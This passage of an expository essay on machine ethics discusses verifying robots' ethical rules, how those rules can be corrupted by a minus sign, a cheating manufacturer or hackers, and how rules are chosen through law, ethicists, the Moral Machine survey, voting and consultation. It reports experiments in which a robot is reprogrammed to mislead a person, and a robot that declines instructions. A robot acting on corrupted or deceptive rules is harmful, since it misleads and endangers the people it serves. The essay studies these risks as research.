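| No intended consequence is bad | The home intends the lights to be on, which scores −1 | No |
| Some intended consequence is good | The home intends the lights to be on (−1) and people to leave (0) | No |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | The lights being on (−1) lead to people being safe (+10) | No |
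| The total is positive | −1 + 10 = 9 | Yes |

Dennis and Fisher blame only the fourth condition. The second and third also fail in the example as printed, apparently because of slips in a simplified listing. Elsewhere in the paper, the intended result of turning on the lights is that people can see. If the program uses that result instead, and also lists safety as an intended result of evacuating, both conditions hold.

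The fourth condition still fails. Juno counts one thing as the cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. It tests this by switching off the first in the model and recalculating the rest. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a cause of their safety, and because the lights have a negative score, the principle forbids the plan.

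The other three options fail the fifth condition, which requires a total above 0. Attempting an evacuation in the dark gets nobody out, so the total is 0. Turning on the lights alone gives −1, and doing nothing gives 0. The formal principle therefore permits none of the four options, not even doing nothing. In daylight, the home could evacuate people without turning on the lights, for a total of 10 and no bad consequence, so an engineer who tested the program only by day would have missed the problem.

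The researchers who built Juno could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards scoring the lights 0 and treating electricity use as a separate consequence further down the chain. If the model then removes only the electricity use, people are still safe, so nothing bad is a means to their safety and the home can evacuate them.

This fixes the example but weakens the principle. Dennis and Fisher mention the well-known case where someone could save five people by pushing a bystander into the path of a runaway trolley. The principle would normally forbid this, because the harm to the bystander is the means of stopping the trolley. But if a programmer made the same change, giving the collision a score of 0 and listing the bystander's death as a further consequence, the program would permit the push. Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect depends on how the programmer divides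 up the events, and the formulas do not determine how to do that.

### One changed line of code

The smart home's engineers had good intentions. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) examined what happens if somebody deliberately gives a robot bad rules. In their imagined example, a woman plays a shell game against a swindler and bets on which cup hides a ball. Her robot assistant can detect the ball and points to the right cup.

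The researchers built a version of this with two Nao humanoids, each 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for the woman and walked towards one of two floor positions that served as buttons. The other, the assistant, had information on which button was correct. About once a second, it simulated five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The simulation assumed that the "woman" would always follow the pointing.

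The assistant scored each predicted outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant calculated one score for the "woman" (q_h) and one for itself (q_e), then chose the option with the highest total. The researchers changed only the line of code that calculated this total.

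| Version | Total | If the "woman" heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the correct button itself and blocks her | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

All three versions predict outcomes equally well, and each chooses the option that its line of code ranks highest. A proof that the program always chooses its top-ranked option would work as well for the aggressive robot as for the ethical one.

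The experiments do not measure how well a robot could deceive a person, because the "woman" was another robot programmed to follow its advice. The authors later called the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone require the same knowledge. But the demonstration is useful because it clearly separates the two achievements. The aggressive robot had all the difficult parts of the ethical one and differed from it only by a minus sign.

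### Testing what the robot does

All four faults are easier to find by checking what the robot does than by reading its rules. Dennis and Fisher recommend scenario tests like the one for the aircraft's emergency landing, with the right action decided in advance. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuated people in a fire, day or night. Such a test can expose the fault even if nobody has noticed how the lights affect safety. Similar tests could check that the rehabilitation robot alerts the nurse whenever exercise has caused pain, and that the shell-game assistant never points to the wrong button.

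The expected answers must come from a source other than the rules under test. In the 750 tests of SLEEC@run.time, they came from those rules. For the patient with the sore knee, the expected answer in such a test would be the next exercise, so the robot would pass.

Scenario tests also require engineers to think of the scenario and agree on the right answer, and people disagree about many trolley cases. If the engineers supply the robot's beliefs directly, the tests will not catch false beliefs the robot would form on its own. A test that sets humanAssents to false does not check whether the speech software recognizes a refusal, so the engineers would also need to test the robot with people who refuse help in different voices and states of distress.

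Some researchers argue that if a program states its values and priorities openly, the people affected can approve them, and the system is then correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample. A resident would probably agree that safety matters far more than electricity and that nobody should use harm as a means to good. The fault appears only when the program combines these statements, and even the system's builders missed it. Approval would be more useful if residents saw how the home would act in several fires, rather than a list of principles. It would still matter whom the engineers asked, because the swindler would approve the aggressive assistant.

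### When the rules change

A robot's rules may change after they have been approved and tested. SLEEC@run.time lets engineers upload new rules while the robot is working, and De Sanctis and colleagues suggest adapting rules to individual users' preferences. This is convenient if a patient's needs change, but the earlier tests covered only the old rules.

Dennis and Fisher consider a robot that learns its users' values over time and writes them down as explicit rules. They suggest that the robot recheck itself against standard scenarios after each change and warn if a user's preferences appear to conflict with ordinary ethics. This check would immediately catch the minus sign in the shell-game assistant. It would be less effective against someone who could edit both the scenarios and the rules, so the two need separate protection.

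In the later version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) describe three ways a robot's rules could be corrupted. A manufacturer might insert subtly exploitative behaviour, much as Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests. A user or support engineer might choose dangerous settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They think explicit rules make this last danger worse, because so much of the robot's behaviour depends on a small piece of code. The argument is partly convincing, but a small piece of code is also easier to inspect and compare with an approved copy.

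For the second danger, they recommend denying users and support engineers access to the ethical settings, which would also rule out some of the personal adjustments that De Sanctis and colleagues want. Encryption could help against hackers, though they doubt it would stop the most determined. They conclude that engineering cannot guarantee that a robot's ethics are secure, and call for regulation and legislation, with responsibility always resting on people. Laws could specify who may change a robot's rules and punish a manufacturer that corrupts them, but would do less to deter an anonymous hacker.

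The authors also became more skeptical between the two versions. In 2016, they supported ethical robots as long as laws governed their use. In 2018, they seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all, even with strong governance.

Both versions describe a robot that must confirm its rules with a secure server. If the check fails, the robot shuts down in the 2016 version, but keeps running without its ethical rules in the 2018 version. With the first design, an ALMI robot that failed the check could not call for help if its user fell. With the second, no rule would stop it from making a call she had refused.

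## How have the rules been chosen?

Designers can protect a robot's rules from tampering without having a good reason for choosing them. They have drawn on five main sources for the rules: existing law, the judgement of ethicists, surveys of the public, consultation with the people a robot affects, and published standards. Language models can also generate rules, as with the robot constitutions, but people still choose the source material and how to test the rules.

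### Existing law

Engineers who take their rules from the law can point to a recognised authority for them, because legislatures and treaty conferences make the law and courts settle disputes about what it means. The prohibitions in Arkin's governor came partly from the laws of war, and the uncrewed aircraft that had to choose a landing site normally followed the Rules of the Air.

Legal rules are harder to program when their terms are vague. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) includes two legal rules for a robot that helps people dress. One requires the robot to tell the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. That is easy to program, because the robot has a record of when the software is running. The other requires the robot to collect only the minimum personal information. The robot also monitors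 the user's health through cameras and a smart watch, so somebody has to decide the minimum amount of video or heart-rate data it needs to do this.

The laws of war have the same problem with higher stakes. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, but it gives no figure, so Arkin's group had to invent a table of permitted damage. Traffic codes combine exact speed limits with a general duty to drive carefully. Human drivers interpret that duty while driving, and a court may later find that they got it wrong. An engineer has to set many of the thresholds in advance, which means making decisions that legislators left open.

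Obeying the law can also be wrong. English law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, so a person who walks past someone lying on the pavement usually commits no offence. A delivery robot that only obeyed the law could do the same. The law can even forbid the better action, such as speeding to get a dying passenger to hospital. Citizens can check whether a law came from the proper authority and campaign to change it, but neither shows that the law is right.

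### Cases on which ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson (2014) leave the choice of rules to ethicists. They argue that ethicists often agree about particular cases even though they disagree about general theories. Their program, GenEth, infers a principle from ethicists' verdicts on such cases.

In one set of cases, a car can take control from its driver. In one of these, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, with nothing ahead to hit. An ethicist identifies the duties involved and scores how far each action satisfies or violates them.

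| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so in this case a gain of 2 in lane-keeping outweighs a loss of 2 in autonomy.

GenEth looks for conditions on these differences that accept every choice the ethicist preferred and reject the opposite choice. It starts with a principle that accepts everything and tightens it. In an earlier case, the driver moved into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judged that the car should not interfere. From that case alone, GenEth derived the condition

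Δautonomy ≥ −1

where Δ is the difference between the two actions. The condition rejects any action that costs 2 points of autonomy, so it gives the wrong answer for the drifting driver. GenEth therefore changes the principle to

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The second part lets the car take control from the drifting driver, and the first still protects the driver who moved over for a good reason.

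If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, add a duty that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. In one case, braking for a bale of hay would cause a crash from behind, so the ethicist widened the scale for imminent harm from ±1 to ±2.

The principle GenEth derived from six driving cases has five alternative conditions. One is met by any action that improves lane-keeping, and another by any action that better prevents imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, and the car could take control only by steering back. Taking control is preferable under the first condition, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the second. Each action then counts as preferable to the other, which amounts to a tie in GenEth's scheme. Anderson and Anderson expect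 more cases to refine the principle, but someone would have to think of this case to add it.

### Testing the ethicists' principle

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by comparing its answers with those of five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. The paper gives 28 questions for each subject, but 140 answers from five ethicists fit 28 questions in total.

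One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so much of the test measured whether other ethicists shared the verdicts it was given. This supports the claim that ethicists often agree on such cases, but it is weaker evidence that the principle handles new cases well. The test included no patients or drivers.

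The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The ALMI robot faces a similar problem when a user falls and refuses help. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to give such sensitive decisions to a machine.

The Andersons also used their method to program a Nao humanoid that reminds patients to take medicine. The robot follows a principle shaped by the ethicists' verdicts. According to *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' Scientific American article about the work, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the greatest harm a missed dose could cause and how soon it could occur, and these figures determine when the robot stops deferring to the patient.

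The Andersons would not let a machine decide on its own where ethicists disagree. This is sensible if the decision can wait for a person. But ethicists might disagree about whether a robot should call someone when a user has fallen and refused help. In that case, calling a person to decide would already override the refusal.

### Asking the public

In the Moral Machine survey, visitors to a website chose who should die when a self-driving car could not save everyone. In a typical scenario, the car's brakes fail, and it can continue into three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

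People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for younger characters than for older ones, so if one group or the other had to die, people saved the younger group about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

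Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters.

| Cluster | Main members | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Contains Scandinavian and Commonwealth groups with similar preferences |
| Eastern | Many East Asian and Islamic countries | Much weaker preference for saving the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for saving the young, women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

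The clusters differed mainly in how strongly people held these preferences. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports that people all over the world shared the same nine preferences. But clusters can hide differences between countries. Awad and colleagues found a similar, weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers in all three clusters, whereas *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found a much stronger preference for pedestrians in Japan than in the UK.

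The respondents chose to take part, so even millions of answers may not represent a country's population. Awad and colleagues point out that respondents in countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to those of American respondents, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the survey measured real cultural differences, but the correlation doesn't correct for who visited the website.

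The scenarios also make deaths certain. Cars more often have to distribute small risks, for example when positioning themselves between a cyclist and oncoming traffic. People's preferences about who should die when a death is certain may not show how they want a car to divide those risks.

### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using the Moral Machine data to make decisions. They had about 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or 14 each on average. Their method has four steps:

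1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a model of each person's preferences.
3. Combine the models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would vote, and follow the result.

The car would take the last step only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

In the version they built, each feature of an outcome has a weight, and the combined model averages everyone's weights. Suppose the average weights are 0.5 for each person saved and an extra 0.8 for each child. Saving one child then scores 1.3 and saving two elderly people scores 1.0, so the car saves the child. The model assumes individual scores vary around these averages in a bell curve. It predicts that about 62% of voters would agree, which is Φ(1.3 − 1.0), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

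With three or more outcomes, different voting rules can produce different winners. One rule might count first choices, while another awards points for every place in a voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model of preferences, the outcome with the highest average score is a winner under all the common rules. The car can therefore find a winner quickly, without anyone picking a voting rule.

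Averaging can still leave a minority with no influence. Suppose 60% of voters want priority for children and 40% want priority for the elderly, equally strongly. The average favours children by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a car choosing between one child and one elderly person would always save the child. A lottery weighted by votes would follow the minority in 40% of cases, but choosing a lottery over an average is itself a moral decision. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how this voting system treats groups with different preferences. It studies groups whose members all agree, and argues that the fairness problems it finds would not simply disappear if members disagreed.

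### Why preferences do not settle what is right

Noothigattu and colleagues defend voting by arguing that ethicists have debated the correct principles for centuries without agreeing, so society needs an approximation. They also cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes. This works only when the mistakes differ from person to person, so it does not remove a prejudice that most voters share, such as the preference for executives over homeless people.

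*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* shows how much of the survey concerns features that ethical theories ignore. It compares several theories with the choices of the 51,122 respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas once. It leaves out social status, sex and fitness because none of the theories treats people differently on those grounds. A voting system could also leave them out, but only if someone overruled the voters.

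*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes the more basic objection that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system makes "credible" decisions, which does not mean ethical ones. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly asks how anyone could tell that a system's choice is moral, and notes that the original survey was meant only to describe people's preferences. Engineers can test whether the program predicts votes correctly, but even a program that predicted every vote would make the wrong decision whenever the voters did.

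The regional differences do not answer this objection either. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if right and wrong depend on a culture's beliefs, the same action by a car can be right in one country and wrong in another. If morality is universal, two cultures that give opposite answers cannot both be right. The survey contains no evidence about which view is correct.

Public opinion still matters for practical reasons. Awad and colleagues say that it should not necessarily be the main authority on ethical policy, but that people may refuse to buy cars whose rules they find repugnant. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the UK's principles of robotics, takes a similar view in an interview, *How do we regulate robo-morality?* (Weng, 2016). She says surveys show how readily people would accept a regulation, but judging whether it would work takes expertise.

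### Germany's rules for automated driving

A commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published ethical rules for automated driving in 2017. In 2018, Awad and colleagues called them the only official guidelines so far for a car's ethical choices. The commission did not simply follow public preferences.

| Choice in an unavoidable crash | Moral Machine respondents | German rules |
|---|---|---|
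| Humans or animals | Strongly prefer humans | Give human life priority |
| More lives or fewer | Strongly prefer more | Leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few to save many |
| Younger or older people | Strongly prefer the young | Forbid any distinction by age or other personal features |

A car that followed the survey and saved a child over an elderly person because of age would break the German rules. Awad and colleagues warn that officials who give children no special status must explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This is a reason to prepare an explanation, but it does not show that the commission was wrong. Its rule treats all human lives as equally valuable, and many people would accept that principle even if they would save the child themselves. The rule is also easier to follow, because the car does not have to estimate anyone's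 age before a crash.

Another rule forbids those involved in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. Engineers would have to decide whether a pedestrian who crosses against the lights counts as involved. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of such pedestrians. They suggest this limits how widely the German rule would apply.

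The commission's rules also leave gaps. The ban on considering personal features does not determine which of two people a car should hit if it must hit one. If engineers may choose whether a car sacrifices a few people to save many, two German cars could act differently in the same crash and both comply.

### Consulting the people affected

Townsend and colleagues propose that the people affected by a robot help write its rules, alongside carers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others. The process starts from broad principles. For the dressing robot, the researchers take seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and avoiding harm, and add principles from other sources, such as autonomy and privacy.

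The curtain rule shows how the group turns the principle of autonomy into a rule the robot can follow. The group first chooses a proxy, a practical stand-in for the principle, which in this case is following the user's instructions. Engineers then list what the robot can do. It can recognise speech and control the curtains, so the group writes a preliminary rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user asks.

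Next, the group looks for other principles that the rule threatens and adds defeaters to protect them. It repeats this after each change.

| Version of the rule | What it supports | What it compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | Autonomy | Privacy |
| If the user is undressed, keep them closed and explain why | Privacy and explanation | Autonomy and psychological health |
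| If the user is undressed and highly distressed, open them | Autonomy and psychological health | Privacy |

Townsend and colleagues suggest another defeater for when the lights are off at night, since the robot could then open the curtains without exposing the user. The rule also leaves out the option of offering to cover the user first, which a robot built to dress people could do and which might satisfy all three principles.

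The process ends when further changes seem unlikely to improve the rule. But the defeaters also depend on the group's assumptions about the world. Under another of the paper's rules, the robot closes the curtains while dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above. That exception preserves privacy only if there is no tall building opposite.

### What consultation has shown

Townsend and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They list the kinds of people who should take part but do not report how many did. They also do not test whether the process produces better rules than engineers would write on their own.

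Calinescu and colleagues report that potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center in Barcelona helped to define the ALMI robot's two main uses, cooking and emergency calls. This is useful evidence that those tasks matter to the people concerned, but not that they would approve the rule for falls.

Calinescu and colleagues describe a process for choosing the rules like that of Townsend and colleagues. Their evidence for the resulting rules comes from the checks for conflicting and overly restrictive rules. Those checks improved the fall rule, but they do not show that users were better off. To test this, researchers could take one set of rules from the consultation and another from engineers alone, then ask users and carers who helped write neither set to compare how the robot behaves under each in the same situations.

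Townsend and colleagues say that discussion can reveal deeper conflicts than people expected, some of which may have no solution. They value consultation mainly because it makes the rules more legitimate. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel a robot if its stakeholders could not agree on its requirements, and they count that as a good outcome. Cancelling keeps an unacceptable robot out of people's homes, but it could also mean that someone who would have accepted the robot falls with nobody there to call for help.

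### Standards and official principles

Standards bodies and research councils have written rules mostly for the people who make robots. The British Standards Institution first published BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016, and Weng calls it the world's first ethical standard for robots. It helps designers identify ethical hazards and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Calinescu and colleagues cite a 2023 edition.

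IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineering organisation IEEE, sets out a model process for addressing ethical concerns during design. An auditor could check whether a company followed such a process, but a company that followed it fully could still choose a bad rule.

The UK's principles of robotics came from a meeting organised by two research councils in 2010. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) republished the 2011 text without changing the principles. The group at the meeting included people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. They rejected Asimov's laws partly because those laws treat robots as responsible, and called their own principles "rules for robotics (not robots)". The 2016 edition of BS 8611 incorporated the principles.

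The distinction affects what engineers can program. The table summarizes the five principles and gives, for each, an example of a rule that a designer might program into a robot to help meet it. The example rules are not part of the principles.

| Duty on people | Possible rule in a robot |
|---|---|
| Do not design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security | None, because the duty concerns whether to build the robot |
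| Design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law | Stop recording when the user asks |
| Make robots safe and secure | Stop moving when a person comes within half a metre |
| Do not use a robot's apparent emotions to exploit vulnerable users | Do not claim to be lonely when the user wants to switch it off |
| Make it possible to find out who is responsible for a robot | Give the owner's registration number when asked |

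A robot could follow every rule in the right-hand column while its maker broke the duties on the left. For example, it might stop recording on request after the company had already sold the recordings. Designers must also make choices that the principles leave open. Boden and colleagues discuss a robot that continuously collects health data about a vulnerable person. They say the medical benefit must be balanced against that person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, but they give no formula.

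The group worked through disagreements by discussing and redrafting the principles. They spent longest on the fourth, about deception, and left open how an owner could check what a robot is for. They also deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers and owners build self-defence into robots. They intended the principles to inform debate rather than serve as fixed laws. They did not test whether robots designed under the principles treated people better.

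### Values that conflict

No source establishes how to rank values when they conflict. The Andersons' medication robot puts preventing harm above a patient's refusal. The ALMI robot lets a responsive user block an emergency call by refusing it, but only for a minute. In the curtain rule, the user's privacy takes priority over her instruction unless she is distressed enough to override it. Each of these priorities may suit its setting, but different groups chose them by judgement, and another group could reasonably have chosen differently. Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave their principles unranked. Calinescu and colleagues call for methods to help stakeholders agree on an order for each robot.

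The sources also do not settle who has the authority to decide. Noothigattu and colleagues put the law first and turn to voters when the law does not resolve a case. The German commission forbade distinctions by age that most survey respondents favoured. Awad and colleagues say neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers favour hybrid methods, which combine the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. Anyone using such a method must still decide which prevails when the two differ.

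For the ALMI robot, the user might want the final say if she refuses a call for help, while her daughter might want the robot to call after every fall. The manufacturer might prefer too many calls to too few because it fears being sued, and the ambulance service might want fewer unnecessary calls. Consultation could include all four, but somebody would still have to decide whether the user's wishes count for more than the others', and whether that changes if her memory gets worse.

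## Has compliance advanced faster than rule selection, and why?

Engineers have proved that a governor choosing among three tasks follows Asimov's laws, but nobody has shown that consulting users produces a better rule about falls than a few engineers would write alone. This suggests that compliance has advanced faster than rule selection, though a fair comparison needs a measure of progress for each.

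Compliance advances when a guarantee becomes stronger, applies to a more realistic robot or depends on fewer assumptions. Designers make progress on rule selection when they can give better reasons for a robot's rules, for example by showing that people who had no part in writing the rules approve of the resulting behaviour, or that two groups using the same method arrive at similar rules. Publishing more principles counts as progress only if it helps someone justify a rule.

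### Two surveys of the field

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports a search of eight databases that found 48 systems, described in 49 papers, that explicitly take ethical considerations into account. About three-quarters of the systems had a recognisable type of ethical theory built in. Most of these used deontology, which judges an action by whether it follows rules or duties, or consequentialism, which judges it by its results, and some combined types. The other quarter left the choice of theory to whoever installed the system or did not fit the classification.

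No system relied purely on virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that it is hard to apply because it concerns character rather than actions, and that general rules are easier to program than case-by-case judgement. If so, designers chose their theories partly for convenience, which is no reason to think the theories are right.

The survey does not classify systems by whether their designers justified their choice of theory, but there is some indirect evidence. Nearly three-quarters of the systems were not designed for any particular field, such as medicine or driving, so their designers could hardly have shown that specialists in a field accepted the rules.

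The survey also classifies how designers evaluated their systems. Its detailed table has 50 entries, slightly more than the number of systems.

| Evaluation | Entries | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 9 | The system meets its specification |
| Comparison with the judgements of experts or the public | 11 | The system's answers match those people's views |
| Both of the above | 1 | Both |
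| Comparison with laws | 4 | The system follows those laws |
| Worked examples or results that seem reasonable | 14 | Very little |
| None | 11 | Nothing |

Twelve entries involve a comparison with people's judgements and only ten involve a proof, so these figures do not show that researchers neglected the content of the rules. But matching people's judgements is weak evidence that a rule is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that much of the world broadly accepted slavery until about 150 years ago.

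Half of the entries in the earlier table had no evaluation or only an informal one, and a newer survey shows no sign of improvement. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Computational Machine Ethics* that nearly half of the papers on top-down systems, which apply rules or theories chosen in advance, have no evaluation. They do not count worked examples as evaluation. By the same standard, 15 of the 30 top-down entries in the earlier table had none. The comparison is rough because the two surveys share some papers and the newer one is not exhaustive.

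### Evidence on both sides

Few of these systems were robots. Winfield, Michael and colleagues wrote in *Machine Ethics* in 2019 that they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. Three were the Andersons' work with GenEth, Winfield and Vanderelst's Asimov-style robots, and Bringsjord's robot prison guard. For the fourth, Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that declined an instruction if it determined that obeying would harm the robot.

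For the fifth, Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti gave an ethical governor to a robot that monitored conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The robot could detect how loudly the patient spoke, whether the patient stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take medicine. It might then warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before.

All five demonstrations took place in laboratories, and Winfield and colleagues knew of no robot in real use that reasoned explicitly about ethics. The software was also often far from ready for use. Only 27% of the systems in the 2020 survey processed their input automatically, and for most of the others a person had to prepare a description of the situation by hand.

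Organisations published seven sets of ethical principles for AI in 2017 alone. By volume of output, more work went into choosing rules than into making robots obey them. But a robot cannot act on such principles until somebody turns them into rules.

Researchers who work on SLEEC rules describe gaps in both rule selection and compliance. Calinescu and colleagues find a significant gap between the principles in international frameworks and concrete requirements that engineers can verify, which is mainly a problem of rule selection. De Sanctis and colleagues say that researchers have concentrated on eliciting, formalising, validating and verifying rules but have left implementation and testing largely unexplored, which is a problem of compliance. Both can be true, because the first gap comes before a robot has usable rules and the second comes afterwards. Both groups were presenting methods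 to fill the gap they described, which gave them a reason to emphasise it.

The tasks differ most clearly in how the research has built up. In research on compliance, each step removed a weakness in the earlier work. Researchers rebuilt the consequence engine by hand in 2015 to check it, had translated a governor automatically by 2019, and by 2026 could run a checkable model of the rules alongside the robot.

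Work on rule selection has not accumulated in this way. The Andersons consulted ethicists, the Moral Machine researchers asked the public, and Townsend and colleagues proposed bringing together specialists and the people affected. None of them compared these methods on the same robot, so nobody can say whether the later ones are better.

Compliance has therefore advanced faster than rule selection, but only for small sets of formal rules and for decision programs that engineers can inspect, and mostly in simulations and laboratories. Researchers disagree about how settled even this work is. Dennis and Slavkovik reviewed six systems in 2018 and saw clear convergence in how people build them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a broader survey from 2020, reports no agreement on which technique best suits a given ethical theory or which theory best suits a given field.

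### Results that people can check

Compliance may have advanced faster than rule selection because researchers can check whether a machine follows a given rule. Tolmeijer and colleagues compare ethical machines with a thermostat, which works if it turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a threshold. There is no equally objective standard for whether a robot cares for elderly people in a morally appropriate way.

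If this explanation is right, the parts of rule selection that are easy to check should also have advanced quickly, and the parts of compliance that are hard to check should have lagged. Both have happened. Software can find conflicts in a set of SLEEC rules in less than a minute, because a conflict is a matter of logic. Showing that a robot always opens the curtains for a highly distressed user would be much harder, because engineers have no simple test for distress.

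The surveys only partly support the explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that most systems that learn from examples are evaluated, often because a collection of human judgements provides answers to compare with. But top-down systems can also be checked against their own rules, and nearly half of the papers on them include no evaluation, probably because many designers never finished building what they proposed.

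Researchers have tried to set a separate pass mark for ethical behaviour. Winfield and colleagues describe a test, proposed by Allen and colleagues, in which a judge compares pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine, and picks the less moral action in each pair. The machine passes if the judge picks the person's action more often. Allen and colleagues recognised that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly and tolerate less harm from a machine than from another person.

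Arnold and Scheutz object that such tests assess only a machine's decisions, not its reasons. They recommend verification instead, and Winfield and colleagues strongly agree. Verification would make the machine's reasoning easier to inspect, but it would not show that the specification is right.

### Borrowed tools and borrowed codes

Compliance also had a head start because engineers could use tools from ordinary software verification, such as the Java checker on which AJPF is based. If that is why it advanced faster, it should lose its lead where those tools do not work. Dennis and Fisher support this prediction, saying that top-down systems are generally easier to verify because of the long history of verifying symbolic programs, whereas formally verifying purely learned behaviour may currently be beyond what researchers can do.

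But rule selection also had earlier work to build on, in moral philosophy, law and professional ethics. Zhong and colleagues found more work on medicine than on most other fields, and suggest that this may be because medicine already had established ethical principles. Earlier work can therefore help with either task, but the existing tools for compliance were probably more useful because they included a way to tell when the job was finished.

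A third explanation is that engineers could postpone choosing rules by using a stand-in ethical code. If so, the same convenient codes should keep appearing in work on compliance, with little attempt to defend them. Asimov's laws fit this pattern well. Zhong and colleagues call them flawed and fictional, but also one of the few sets of principles that describe how robots should behave.

Researchers could work on compliance without an agreed set of rules because they used stand-in codes such as Asimov's laws. This does not explain why rule selection has been slow, unless the same researchers would otherwise have worked on it. Stand-in codes may also make compliance look easier than it is, because Asimov's laws give a model checker a definite order of priority and a code with unranked principles would not.

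### Disagreement and authority

Moral disagreement is the most familiar explanation. Zhong and colleagues report that many of the problems McLaren listed in 2006 persist. His list includes the lack of agreement on the best ethical theory and the difficulty of connecting abstract rules with specific situations.

Disagreement explains only part of why rule selection has lagged. If it were the main cause, rule selection should have stalled on dilemmas but gone well on everyday matters. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that extremely difficult dilemmas are rare in ordinary life, and that experts and the public widely agree on how to behave in many fields. Yet the rules for everyday matters, such as opening curtains or reminding someone to eat, also have little evidence to support them.

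The difficulty of choosing rules also slows work on compliance. Dennis and Fisher point out that if people cannot define the correct output for a given situation, engineers will struggle to state a general property to prove.

The last explanation is that no institution has clear authority to choose a robot's rules. If this is right, designers will have usable rules where such an institution exists and will improvise elsewhere. The field-specific rules that Zhong and colleagues list come largely from areas where a state or profession already issues guidance. They include the laws of war, the Rules of the Air, traffic laws and the principles of biomedical ethics.

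Many institutions, by contrast, have some authority over a care robot. For the ALMI robot, Calinescu and colleagues list UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's AI principles, international standards, the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and guidance from several British bodies. The people writing the fall rule still had to decide how long a user's refusal should block an emergency call.

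An official body can settle a question without public agreement. Germany's commission on automated driving, for example, could forbid distinctions by age even though most survey respondents favoured them.

The evidence best supports the explanations based on checkable results and clear authority, but it comes from comparing a few cases that differ in many ways. Aviation, for instance, has both a recognised authority and situations that are easier to describe than those in a home.

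### Leaving the choice to others

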